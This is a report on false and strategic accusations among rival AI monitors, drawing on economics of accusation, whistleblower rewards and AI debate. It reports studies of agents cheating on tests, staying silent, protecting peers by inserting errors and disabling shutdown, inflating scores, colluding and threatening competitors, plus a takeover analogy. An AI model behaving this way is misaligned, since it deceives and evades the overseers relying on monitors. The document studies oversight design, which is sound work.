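# False accusations between rival AI systems that monitor each other

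## How competing AI systems come to monitor each other

An AI monitor is a model that reads records of another AI system's activity and flags apparent rule violations. AI developers already use monitors inside their own companies, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes. AI agents do part of a company's research and engineering. These agents are language models that can act through tools, for instance by writing and running code. A separate model reviews the transcripts of their work, and human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond.

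When one company owns both the monitoring system and the system it monitors, it has little to gain from a wrongful accusation. Several proposals would have competitors do the monitoring instead. A competitor has a motive to look hard for violations, but it also gains when its rival is punished, even if the rival did nothing wrong.

In this report, the reporter is the system, firm or person that alleges a violation, and the target is the one accused. The verifier is the AI model, auditor or agency that checks a report before a penalty follows. A false report, whether mistaken or deliberate, alleges a violation that did not occur. No formal regime is yet known in which rival AI systems police each other, so much of the evidence on false reports comes from simulations and from other fields where people and firms accuse their competitors.

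### Why anyone would want rivals to watch each other

The most obvious reason AI systems monitor each other is the volume of their interactions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) contrasts human governance, which deals with perhaps thousands of transactions and dozens of regulated firms, with systems in which thousands of agents may interact millions of times a day. The paper says that human oversight cannot operate at that scale, but that full automation risks blind spots that agents learn to exploit. A developer can attach a trusted monitor to each of its own agents, but this is much harder when many owners deploy agents in the same place. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) therefore delegates supervision to the other agents there.

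Those agents also see things that people do not. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on AI systems that report misconduct inside AI companies, points out that research agents already read file systems and staff messages as they work. Employees may lose that first-hand knowledge as AI takes over more of the research.

Another reason to use a competing system as a monitor is its independence. A monitor built on the same model as its target may miss the same things or go easy on it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had one model grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore inflated the scores of models weaker than itself, in some cases most visibly those from its own developer.

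Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of switching to another developer's model. On one leaderboard of 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Sharing a developer raised that rate by only about two percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation rise in either model's accuracy raised it by more than five. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

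None of these studies tested monitors in operation, and models might differ more in what they treat as a violation than in how they answer exam questions. Still, agreement from a second developer's model is probably much weaker evidence for an accusation than a second independent opinion would be.

### Three settings

Shared platforms are the setting closest to a working experiment. Ye and Steinhardt simulate marketing agents that compete for votes on social media, chatbots that compete for users, and fishing agents that share a lake. Each agent receives the rules in ordinary language (the marketing rules come from Meta's advertising policies) and may report any other agent. In the simplest version, a single report removes the target, which then earns nothing. Total reward is limited, so a removal leaves more for the remaining agents.

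Idowu and colleagues describe a variant with a bounty pool, which pays an agent for flagging another's suspicious conduct once an automated or human overseer confirms the flag. This check keeps false reporters from collecting the bounty, but it may not undo the damage to the target. An accusation can burden and delay its target whatever the outcome, which is called process harm. Idowu and colleagues list strategic false reports against competitors as an open problem. They add that AI reports can take a lot of work to check when they offer opaque internal data or a probability instead of the emails and documents a human whistleblower would bring, and that a flood of false flags could then overwhelm the system.

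In the second setting, one developer checks another's model. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, proposed in July 2026 that leading developers get a week or two of early access to each other's new models. The government would step in only if a company had flagged a security issue and was not working to fix it. In *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes him as saying, "Competitors can keep each other honest." Musk was then in a court fight with OpenAI, whose models xAI would review.

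Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share information about vulnerabilities and threats but not unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to each other for safety tests in 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Some people in AI safety want one developer's model to continuously monitor the most sensitive work of another developer's agents. Such arrangements give a reviewer some influence over a competitor's release date, and a baseless allegation that takes two weeks to dismiss could greatly benefit the firm that made it.

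The third setting is an agreement between companies or states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping to a deal on AI. One option is a mutually trusted AI system that evaluates a country's models and reports only the verdict, so that no secrets leak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) compares such AI auditors with fixed tests and human inspectors. An AI auditor could invent new tests during an inspection, as a human could, and the parties could wipe its memory afterwards. Nobody knows when AI will be reliable enough for this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Thiergart work, published a *Summary* (2026) of their report that still makes the idea conditional on "the right capabilities and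 scaffolding".

The auditor has to be "mutually trusted" because, if one government built it, the other would have good reason to treat an adverse finding as an accusation by a rival.

### Mistaken, fabricated, exaggerated and well-timed reports

*AIs as Whistleblowers* has an example that shows how reports can go wrong. An AI system notices that someone has removed three cases from a safety test, with the note "remove flaky tests". It looks like sabotage. The system checks the history and finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, so it files nothing. With small changes to the facts, the same event could produce quite different reports:

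- **Honest mistake.** The reporter never checks the history and alleges a sabotage that it believes in.
- **Fabricated report.** The reporter has read the history and knows that the change was legitimate, but alleges sabotage anyway. Or it invents the deletion outright.
- **Exaggerated report.** The engineers did skip a required sign-off. The reporter presents this as deliberate concealment of a dangerous model, or presents a suspicion as proof.
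- **True report, chosen or timed to hurt.** The reporter describes the missing sign-off accurately, having sat on it for two months until the week of the target's product launch. It has kept quiet about the same lapse at a firm it does not compete with.

Mistakes and fabrications both count as false reports. A strategic report is one made to harm a competitor, and it can be fabricated, exaggerated or true.

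An outsider can rarely tell whether a false report is a mistake or a fabrication, because that depends on what the reporter believed. Ye and Steinhardt avoid the problem by counting a report as false whenever their AI judge has found no violation by the target, whatever the reporter's motive. That is a sensible way to count, but a rule that punishes reporters on the same basis will also punish honest ones, and there may be many of them. *AIs as Whistleblowers* warns that AI systems could produce an enormous number of false alarms because they have less context than human staff and are worse at judging how sure to be. The essay also warns that people might fabricate evidence or use the reporting channel to damage colleagues' careers.

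A true report timed to benefit the reporter needs different treatment again, because the violation happened. A verifier that discards the report because of the reporter's selfish motive lets a violator go.

### What rare violations do to the numbers

Even an unbiased monitor can be wrong in most of its accusations if violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 AI systems operate under a rule and 20 of them violate it. A monitor catches 90% of the violators and wrongly accuses 5% of the rest. It makes 18 true accusations and 49 false ones, so only 27% of its accusations are true, even though it is right about roughly 95% of the systems.

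If rivals accuse a further 10% of the compliant systems, they add 98 false reports and identify no additional violators. There are then 18 true reports and 147 false ones, so the share of reports that are true falls to 11%.

If every report brings a penalty, as in Ye and Steinhardt's simplest mechanism, the same figures give the two rates by which they compare mechanisms. The true positive rate is the share of violators who are penalised, here 90%. The false positive rate is the share of compliant parties who are penalised, and the rivals raise it from 5% to 15%. Write $p$ for the share of systems that violate the rule, $t$ for the true positive rate and $f$ for the false positive rate. Then

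$$\text{share of reports that are true} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

With $p$ at 2% and $t$ at 90%, $f$ has to stay below about 1.8% for even half the reports to be true.

A verifier that upholds 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones would reduce wrongful penalties. Before the rivals join in the reporting, penalties would fall on about 16 violators and 5 compliant systems. Afterwards, they would still fall on about 16 violators but also on about 15 compliant systems, so nearly half of those penalised would have done nothing wrong. The verifier would also have to check 165 reports instead of 67 to catch the same violators.

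Those calculations assume that the verifier's mistakes are independent of the monitor's. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest they might, the verifier will uphold far more than a tenth of the monitor's honest mistakes.

### Monitors that stay silent

Rival monitors could also fail to report violations, because an agent that sees a peer break a rule may come to treat the violation as normal and then have little reason to report it. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave teams of agents coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In some teams, a scripted teammate announced in the group chat that it had cheated and that everyone did so when tests were broken. The other agents then cheated slightly more often than when the teammate stayed silent (66.2% against 62.9%). Among those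 that cheated, 13.7% claimed that cheating was normal, against 3.4% with a silent teammate. The agents in this study were teammates, not competitors.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a real incident in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board, many of them to take part in a hacking attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, searched about 1,300 transcripts from these agents and found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans, but none did. The agents came from a single developer and had much the same goal, which was to cheat the same test. Rivals with opposed goals might behave differently.

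Other models have gone beyond silence and acted to protect another model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models from six developers and found that all of them did this, at rates of up to 99% when the other model had been cooperative. They put deliberate errors in their answers and disabled shutdown processes. The researchers had told them only about past interactions with the other model and had not instructed them to protect it. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists score inflation as one form of this behavior, and a monitor that inflates its target's scores conceals the target's faults.

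Some people expect that AI systems, once capable enough, will normally not report each other. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticizes all such schemes, including debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge. It compares them to a city of sociopaths that a few children govern by keeping the factions at odds. The children can pay informers from a treasure chest, but only until the sociopaths are able to seize it. It adds that a monitor has to be clever enough to see through its target's tricks yet dumb enough not to be a threat itself. If this is right, false accusations are a problem only until AI systems can take what they want. However, the argument relies mostly on analogy and doesn't specify the level of capability at which informing stops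 being worthwhile.

According to Idowu and colleagues, stable collusion is easier among a small number of parties that meet repeatedly, can observe each other and stand to gain a lot together. It also requires a credible way to punish defectors, and weak outside monitoring helps it. A handful of leading models that review each other every few months would meet several of these conditions, while thousands of agents that come and go on a public platform would meet fewer.

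One remedy is to reward whichever agent reports first, so that none can rely on the others' silence. Idowu and colleagues suggest that agents could get around this by taking turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards, or by punishing an informer in later dealings. A false report would be an effective punishment, so the power to accuse may discourage agents from reporting. Ye and Steinhardt saw rare instances of something similar in their simulations, where misaligned agents tried to threaten competitors or recruit other agents into filing reports.

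## Economic theory of accusing a competitor

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to accuse a rival of something the rival did not do. Let $q$ be the chance that the target gets a penalty anyway, and $G$ what that penalty is worth to the reporter. Let $D$ be the reporter's gain from process harm, which it collects whatever the verdict. Filing the report costs $c$. With probability $r$ someone catches the reporter, which then pays a penalty $F$. The false report pays when

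$$qG + D - c - rF > 0$$

If a reporter would gain 100 from a penalty on its competitor, and a good verifier upholds only 5% of false reports, the expected gain from that penalty is 5. The reporter also picks up business worth 3 while the competitor is busy defending itself, and filing costs 1. With no penalty for false reports, a false report is therefore worth 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 on average. If half of false reporters are caught, the penalty for a false report, $F$, must exceed 14 to deter it.

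Even if the verifier never upheld a false report ($q = 0$), filing one would still be worth 2, because the accuser gains more from the harm the review process does to its rival than it loses by filing. To remove the incentive, the verifier would also have to dismiss false reports quickly.

Catching half of all false reporters is optimistic, since clearing the target does not prove that the reporter lied. If $r$ is 5%, the penalty $F$ has to exceed 140, which is more than the reporter could gain from the target's punishment. Exaggerated reports are even harder to deter because they start from a real act, so they succeed more often and are harder to expose. With $q$ at 20% and $r$ at 10%, an exaggerated report is worth 22 to the reporter before any penalty, and $F$ must exceed 220.

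The inequality covers a single report by a firm that cares only about its average profit, and it leaves out retaliation. Suppose an investigation costs the target 10 and a penalty costs it 100. Being accused then costs 15 on average, while accusing earns 7. If two firms accuse each other, each ends up about 8 worse off, yet each does better by accusing, whatever the other does. If they meet often enough, they may settle on a truce, but it would probably stop true reports too.

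### How many rivals there are

The size of $G$ depends on how many firms share the benefit. If $n$ equal firms divide a fixed market, each has $1/n$ of it. Remove one and each survivor has $1/(n-1)$, a gain of

$$\frac{1}{n-1} - \frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}$$

If all firms have equal market shares and an accusation drives its target out, the survivors each gain an equal part of the target's share. The reporter therefore gains 1/6 of the market when there are three firms and 1/90 when there are ten. It bears the whole cost of the accusation but shares the benefit with the other survivors. In the ten-firm market, those eight firms take eight-ninths of what the target loses.

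If the market is worth 600, the three-firm case gives the $G$ of 100 used above. With ten firms, $G$ falls to 6.7, and if the gain from process harm shrinks in proportion, $D$ falls to 0.2. The false report now brings in about 0.53 and costs 1 to file, so it is unprofitable even without a penalty. But if AI cuts the filing cost to 0.1, the report becomes profitable again. Ten firms also have 90 possible pairs of reporter and target, while three firms have six, so a crowded market with free filing could produce far more false reports than a concentrated one.

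The formula assumes that the target's customers divide evenly among the remaining firms. But the firm with the most similar product may take most of them, and it would then have a strong motive to accuse even in a crowded market. The formula also assumes that customers stay in the market. If a scandal at one AI developer put buyers off AI products in general, the accuser would lose business too.

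### Process harm and rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) presents the standard theory of why burdening a competitor is profitable. It models a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The small firms take the market price as given and produce until one more unit would cost more than it sells for. The dominant firm serves the remaining demand. If the dominant firm raises costs, for example by lobbying for a regulation that is expensive to comply with, the small firms cut their output and the dominant firm can charge more.

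Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, state a sufficient condition for this to be profitable. Write $a$ for the strength of the cost-raising measure, $p$ for the price, $x$ for the dominant firm's original output and $AC$ for its average cost. The measure pays if

$$\left.\frac{\partial p}{\partial a}\right|_{x} > \frac{\partial AC}{\partial a}$$

For complaints against rivals to be profitable, they must raise the price at which a firm can sell its original output by more than they raise its own cost per unit. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 units, and a campaign of complaints costs it 30 cents a unit. If the complaints burden its rivals enough to raise the price by a dollar, its profit rises by $700.

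Salop and Scheffman compare raising a rival's costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rival gives up and hopes to earn the money back later. Raising a rival's costs doesn't require selling at a loss, and it can be profitable immediately even if the rival stays in business. The firm doesn't need large financial reserves either. In their later paper, even a small firm with no power over the price can gain, because the price rises when its competitors' costs do.

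The theory has gaps when applied to accusations, because it includes no claims that could be true or false and no one to verify them. Its main model gives the firm direct control over everyone's costs, but an accuser has that control only if an accusation alone is enough to trigger an investigation or delay a product. If the price rises far enough, some of the burdened firms earn more than before.

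Another difficulty is that the classic model is about costs that rise with output, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*. A legal bill is the same however much the target sells, so it gives a firm that stays in business no direct reason to cut output. It matters most when it drives a firm out of the market or keeps one from entering, which makes small AI developers more vulnerable than large ones. The classic model better fits other kinds of process harm, such as a platform requiring human approval for every action of an accused agent, which makes each action more expensive.

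### Rivals who know the truth

Salop and Scheffman treat the competitor only as a threat. *Private v. public antitrust enforcement* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2008) presents a model in which the competitor also knows more than the government about whether the law was broken. One firm has the chance to do something that either breaks competition law or is simply efficient. Either way, the act would take profits of $T$ from the firm's only rival. The rival knows which kind of act it was, while the government gets a signal that is right more often than not. If the government does not sue, the rival can. The court reaches the right verdict with probability $v$, and a guilty verdict gives the rival its $T$ back.

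Suppose the court rules correctly with probability $v$ and the rival gains $T$ if it wins. The rival sues over an illegal act if $vT$ exceeds its cost of suing, and over a lawful one if $(1-v)T$ does. If $T$ is 100 and the court is right 80% of the time, a justified suit is worth 80 on average and an unjustified one 20. If suing costs 50, the rival sues only over real violations. The other firm knows this, so it never breaks the law and isn't deterred from efficient, lawful acts. In this case, a self-interested accuser produces the best possible outcome.

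If suing costs 1, the rival sues every time. To deter the unjustified suit at that price, the court would have to be right more than 99% of the time. What happens next depends on the cost of defence, which McAfee and colleagues assume is higher than the cost of suing:

| Cost of defence | What the accused firm does |
|---|---|
| Above 80 | Avoids even lawful, efficient acts, because defending them costs more than they earn |
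| Between 20 and 80 | Acts lawfully and faces a suit every time |
| Below 20 | Breaks the law as well, because a guilty verdict only takes back what it gained |

In the top row nobody sues, because the firm has already given up anything its rival could attack. A low number of accusations is therefore poor evidence that a reporting system is working. The bottom row shows a risk of AI that makes both accusation and defence cheap. It would protect innocent firms from ruinous legal bills, but it would also make violations profitable unless penalties rose.

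The rival in this model can also complain to the government for free. It would complain whether or not the act was illegal, so the government learns nothing from the complaint. McAfee and colleagues call this "cheap talk" and suggest charging a fee. If the rival cannot sue by itself, and the government may sue only when the rival pays, a fee between 20 and 80 would bring in only justified complaints.

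The proposed alternative is to let the rival sue but give it only part of what the loser pays. If suing costs 1, the rival's award would have to be between 1.25 and 5. This method controls money that passes through the court, but a firm that takes over its rival's customers keeps that gain whatever the court awards, so the method would do much less to deter accusations made for market share.

### The case for letting rivals accuse

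McAfee and colleagues reasonably take the rival's knowledge as given. They cite the legal economist Steven Shavell, who argued in 1984 that a regulator would have to watch firms almost continuously to learn what their competitors already know. They also cite Joseph Brodley's argument that competitors have the skill and motivation to bring a strong case quickly.

*Rethinking the Key Role of Private Antitrust Enforcement* (Lancieri, 2026) analyzes all 474 antitrust decisions of the US Supreme Court over 130 years and calls private suits irreplaceable. Private suits include those by customers, however, so this is a weaker argument for accusations by competitors. *The Microsoft-Google Antitrust Wars and Public Choice* (Wright, 2010) is much more suspicious of rivals. Wright expects many readers to answer "With skepticism!" when asked how an economist should view Microsoft's apparent role in antitrust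 actions against Google.

Even well-informed rivals report only some violations. McAfee and colleagues note that firms outside a price-fixing cartel may profit from the higher prices and so have little reason to sue. AI developers would have similar incentives. A competitor that skips safety tests to launch early takes business from the others, so they have a reason to report it. They have less reason to report a practice that makes money for the whole industry but harms the public.

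Private parties may also withhold some evidence from the government once they can sue for themselves. *Private antitrust enforcement revisited* notes that they often supply evidence for public cases.

### Rewards and penalties for the reporter

The models so far have no penalty for lying. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, add one. Their reporter is an employee who knows whether the firm broke the law. If the court convicts the firm, the employee gets a reward $R$. If it acquits, the employee pays a sanction $F$. The court convicts an innocent firm with probability $e_p$ and acquits a guilty one with probability $e_n$, both below one half. The employee reports real violations but makes no false reports when

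$$\frac{e_p}{1-e_p} \le \frac{F}{R} < \frac{1-e_n}{e_n}$$

The left-hand side is the odds that a false report succeeds, and the right-hand side is the odds that a true one does. If the court convicts 10% of innocent firms and acquits 20% of guilty ones, and the reward is 90, the sanction must be at least 10 but less than 360. Below 10, the employee accuses the firm whether or not it breaks the law. At 360 or more, the employee never reports, and the firm always breaks the law.

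False reports also weaken deterrence. Suppose a convicted firm pays 100. If employees report only real violations, a violator expects to pay 80 and a law-abiding firm nothing. If they report every firm, a law-abiding firm expects to pay 10, so obeying the law saves it 70 instead of 80.

Retaliation narrows the options, because an employee who expects to lose $P$ by reporting will stay silent unless the reward covers that loss. Buccirossi and colleagues show that a reward of $R = F + 2P$ is always sufficient. A stricter standard of proof makes both true and false reports fail more often. Only a more accurate court makes true reports more attractive and false ones less so.

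Buccirossi and colleagues write that false reports have not been a major problem in several US reward programmes. Their evidence is mostly the agencies' satisfaction and studies of how much fraud the programmes uncover, not a count of false reports. The law sets an employee's reward and can lower it, but it does not set what a competing firm gains when its rival is in trouble. If that gain is 900 on top of a reward of 90, the minimum sanction in the example rises from 10 to 110. A large firm could pay that. Buccirossi and colleagues worry that employees could not, and propose criminal penalties for them. An AI agent with no money of its own would need an owner who is liable for its reports.

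### When filing costs almost nothing

If $c$ is zero in the opening example, the report is worth 8 instead of 7, and the penalty must exceed 16 instead of 14. The change has a larger effect on reports that were not worth filing before. A false report that has one chance in 200 of success and causes no process harm is worth 0.5, which is less than the old filing cost. At a cost of 0.01, it is worth filing, and so are a thousand others like it. The verifier then has less time for each report, so it probably catches fewer false reporters, which lowers $r$, and takes longer to clear the innocent, which raises $D$.

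The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, already accepts tips that are almost free to file. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, and outsiders may submit tips based on public data. *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, Schneier on Security, 2024) argues that firms could use AI to search many competitors at once for possible violations and report them on thin evidence. It also describes how a firm could flood the agency with minor but legitimate tips about its whole industry, so that investigators never get round to the firm itself.

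A few people can already flood a regulator with tips. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* reports that two whistleblowers submitted about 14,000 tips in fiscal 2024, up from 7,000 the year before. Everyone else together submitted about 11,000 in each year, so the two account for the whole increase, though this isn't evidence that either of them used AI.

Other public bodies have seen similar growth. The Ukrainian news article *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026) covers research by Chris Schmitz on 84 possible cases of what Schmitz calls "agentic flooding". Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have risen fivefold since 2022. Schmitz does not claim that AI caused the increases, and some of the new complaints come from people with valid claims who could not have managed to file them before.

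AI may increase process harm while making complaints easier to file. The False Claims Act lets private people sue over fraud against the US government and keep a share of the money recovered. Defence lawyers told Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* that complaints that would once have been a paragraph now run to 10 or 20 pages with citations, and take longer to rebut. These lawyers represent the accused and may be inclined to complain, but longer documents do take longer to answer. AI can also help the verifier. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* suggests using it to sort the more than 45,000 leads of all kinds that the SEC receives each year.

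### Reports that bury other reports

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) explains how too many reports can leave investigators no better off than none would. In its model of money laundering, a bank pays to monitor a transaction and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is criminal. The bank can then file a report, which marks the transaction as suspicious but cannot convey how strong the suspicion is. The government decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

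If the fine is very low, the bank doesn't monitor. A moderate fine makes it monitor and report only the suspicious transactions. A very high fine makes it report everything, to be safe. The government then knows no more than if the bank had reported nothing, and it prosecutes no more launderers, even though the bank has paid for the monitoring and paperwork.

Cheap filing can make the moderate outcome impossible. Let $m$ be the cost of monitoring, $c$ the cost of filing, $p$ the share of transactions that are criminal and $s$ the chance that the bank's signal is right. Some fine will produce honest, selective reporting only if

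$$m \le \frac{(1-p)(2s-1)}{1-s}\,c$$

If 2% of transactions are criminal and the signal is right 90% of the time, a fine can make a bank monitor without making it report everything only if monitoring costs at most 7.8 times as much as filing a report. Such a fine exists if monitoring costs 5 and filing costs 1. If software cuts the filing cost to 0.1, monitoring costs 50 times as much as filing, and any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything.

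Banks over-report because they fear fines, and a rival that over-reported for profit would cause the same loss of information. If rivals accuse every system, guilty or not, the share of accusations that are true equals the share of systems that are violators, which is 2% in the earlier example of 1,000 AI systems. Takáts's mechanism would apply directly to AI monitors whose developers penalise them for missed violations but not for false alarms.

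The evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts found that US banks' reports grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, as fines rose. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the theory, but prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. The two findings are compatible if Italian banks were still in the range where more pressure improves reporting.

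Takáts recommends lower fines for silence and a fee for each report, and warns that the fee may have to rise as technology makes reporting cheaper. In the opening example, a fee just above 8 would deter the false report even if filing were free and nobody ever caught the reporter. A rival whose true report had a 90% chance of success would still have a net gain of about 85. But an honest bystander who gained nothing from the target's punishment would have to pay the same fee, so the fee would tend to leave reporting to competitors.

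## Theory of proof by opposing advocates

Fees and penalties change which reports are filed, but the verifier still has to decide which are true, and it usually knows less than either party. It could judge the arguments and evidence that the reporter and the target present against each other. Economists have studied when opponents reveal the evidence they hold, and computer scientists have studied whether a weak judge can settle a dispute between two much stronger systems.

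### What opponents disclose

A decision-maker can sometimes learn everything from a single biased source. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) assumes that interested parties can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose a rule limits a training run to 7 units of computation, and the verifier knows that the target has a meter reading. A target that used 4 units will show the reading, so the verifier can treat a refusal to show it as an admission of exceeding the limit, without needing information from a competitor.

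That inference works only if the verifier knows what evidence exists and who would want to hide it. A verifier that doesn't know about the meter can't infer anything from its absence. Milgrom and Roberts show that competition can make up for this ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Any fact that bears on the verdict then helps either the reporter or the target, and the party it helps will disclose it.

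Having two parties isn't enough. If both firms broke the limit, neither may want to mention meters. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that competition has no general effect on how much information comes out. It is sure to help only if each party can add to whatever the others have revealed, which a reporter can't do if it has never seen the target's logs.

### Who looks for the evidence

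Often someone has to find the evidence first. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why paying two opposing advocates to do this may cost less than paying one neutral investigator when pay can depend only on the final decision.

A simple version of their model has two possible searches, one for evidence of guilt and one for evidence of innocence. Each costs 10 and succeeds 30% of the time. If only one search succeeds, the verifier rules for that side. If both succeed or both fail, it leaves things as they are.

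A neutral investigator earns a bonus whenever the evidence leads to a ruling. The chance of a bonus is 30% with one search and 42% with both, because the two findings sometimes cancel out. The second search costs 10 and raises the chance by only 12 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least 83 to make that search worthwhile. At that bonus, the investigator earns 35 on average for work that costs 20. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would be large enough. An investigator who found evidence on both sides would also have a reason to hide the evidence for one side.

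Each search could instead go to a separate advocate who earns a bonus only if its own side wins. Each advocate wins 21% of the time, so a bonus of 48 covers the cost of searching, and the two together earn about 20 on average. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to cases where pay depends on the evidence itself, and also finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial experts.

Rival AI developers need no bonus because they already gain or lose from the verdict. But in the ten-firm market described earlier, the reporter gains only a ninth of what the target loses, so the target would spend far more on finding evidence. This makes it easier for violators to escape.

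### When evidence can be forged

Both models fail if the parties can fake evidence. If forgery is free, each side produces documents that favor it whatever happened, and the verifier learns nothing from them. Forgery that costs 20 is still worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning 100 by 30 percentage points, because the expected gain is 30. Treating silence as guilt makes the problem worse, because an innocent target that has lost its records then has a reason to forge new ones.

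AI debate has the same weakness. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), debaters can reveal small pieces of material too large for the judge to read, and the method works only if those pieces are genuine. A debate can't settle how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin. A reporting system would therefore need records that neither party controls, such as meter readings that the hardware signs as it runs.

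### The debate game

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie.

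The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater that makes a false claim has to support it with further claims, at least one of which is also false. Its opponent challenges that one and asks for its support, and the process repeats until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to check. The judge sees only one line of argument, but if both sides choose their moves well, its outcome is evidence about all the lines they could have taken.

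Suppose, for example, that an agreement caps training at $10^{25}$ operations. The target says it used $0.9 \times 10^{25}$, but the reporter says the target exceeded the cap. The training log has 1,048,576 entries, each with a signed meter reading.

1. The target states a total for each half of the log, and the verifier checks that the two add up to the claimed total.
2. The reporter picks the half whose total it says is false.
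3. The target splits that half in two and states both totals, and the reporter picks again.
4. After 20 rounds, one entry is left. The verifier compares it with the meter reading.

If the target's overall total is false, then at every stage at least one of the two half-totals must be false. A reporter that can read the log follows the false totals down to an entry that doesn't match its meter. If the target has told the truth throughout, every path ends at an entry that does match, and the reporter loses. The verifier does 20 additions and one comparison. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

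The work can be even lighter. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a single step that it says is wrong. If the calculation takes $S$ elementary logical operations, the judge has to read at most

$$\log_2 S + 3$$

bits: the location of the disputed step, its result and its two inputs. For a calculation of a billion operations, that is about 33 bits.

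However, the log has to be complete. If the target did some of its training on unmetered hardware, the total may be false even if every entry is correct. The reporter would have to prove that the missing hardware exists, which is a different dispute.

### What the PSPACE result means

Irving and colleagues also prove how much a limited judge could learn from ideal debaters. Alone, the judge can answer only questions it can work out quickly. With one adviser, it can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, like a completed puzzle. With two opposing debaters and enough rounds, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, however long the calculation takes.

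The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge follows a fixed, reliable procedure. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They leave open whether people judge well enough, since people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe.

### False cases that are too large to refute

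The halving procedure needs a reporter that can tell which half is false. The obfuscated-arguments problem arises because sometimes neither side can. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a huge number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them may be impractical. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Its opponent knows that one of these claims is false but not which one.

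A false report could take the same form. For example, a reporter might cite 500 statistical comparisons to accuse a target of training on forbidden data. The accusation holds only if every comparison is right, and one is wrong. The target knows that it never used the data, but it can't find the faulty comparison before the deadline. A verifier that checks ten comparisons at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The verifier also can't reject every long report, because some true reports are just as complicated.

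One reply is to make the party with the claim write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that an honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge checks a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. In the example, the reporter would have to set out every calculation behind the 500 comparisons, and the target could check each one. This method cannot be used for a case that is too large to write out.

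The same method can handle matters of opinion. A debater reviewing research on caffeine might exclude a study and estimate that 75% of human raters would find a serious flaw in it. If its opponent objects, raters look at the study, and the debater wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of human judgments needed grows with the square of how strongly the final answer depends on each one.

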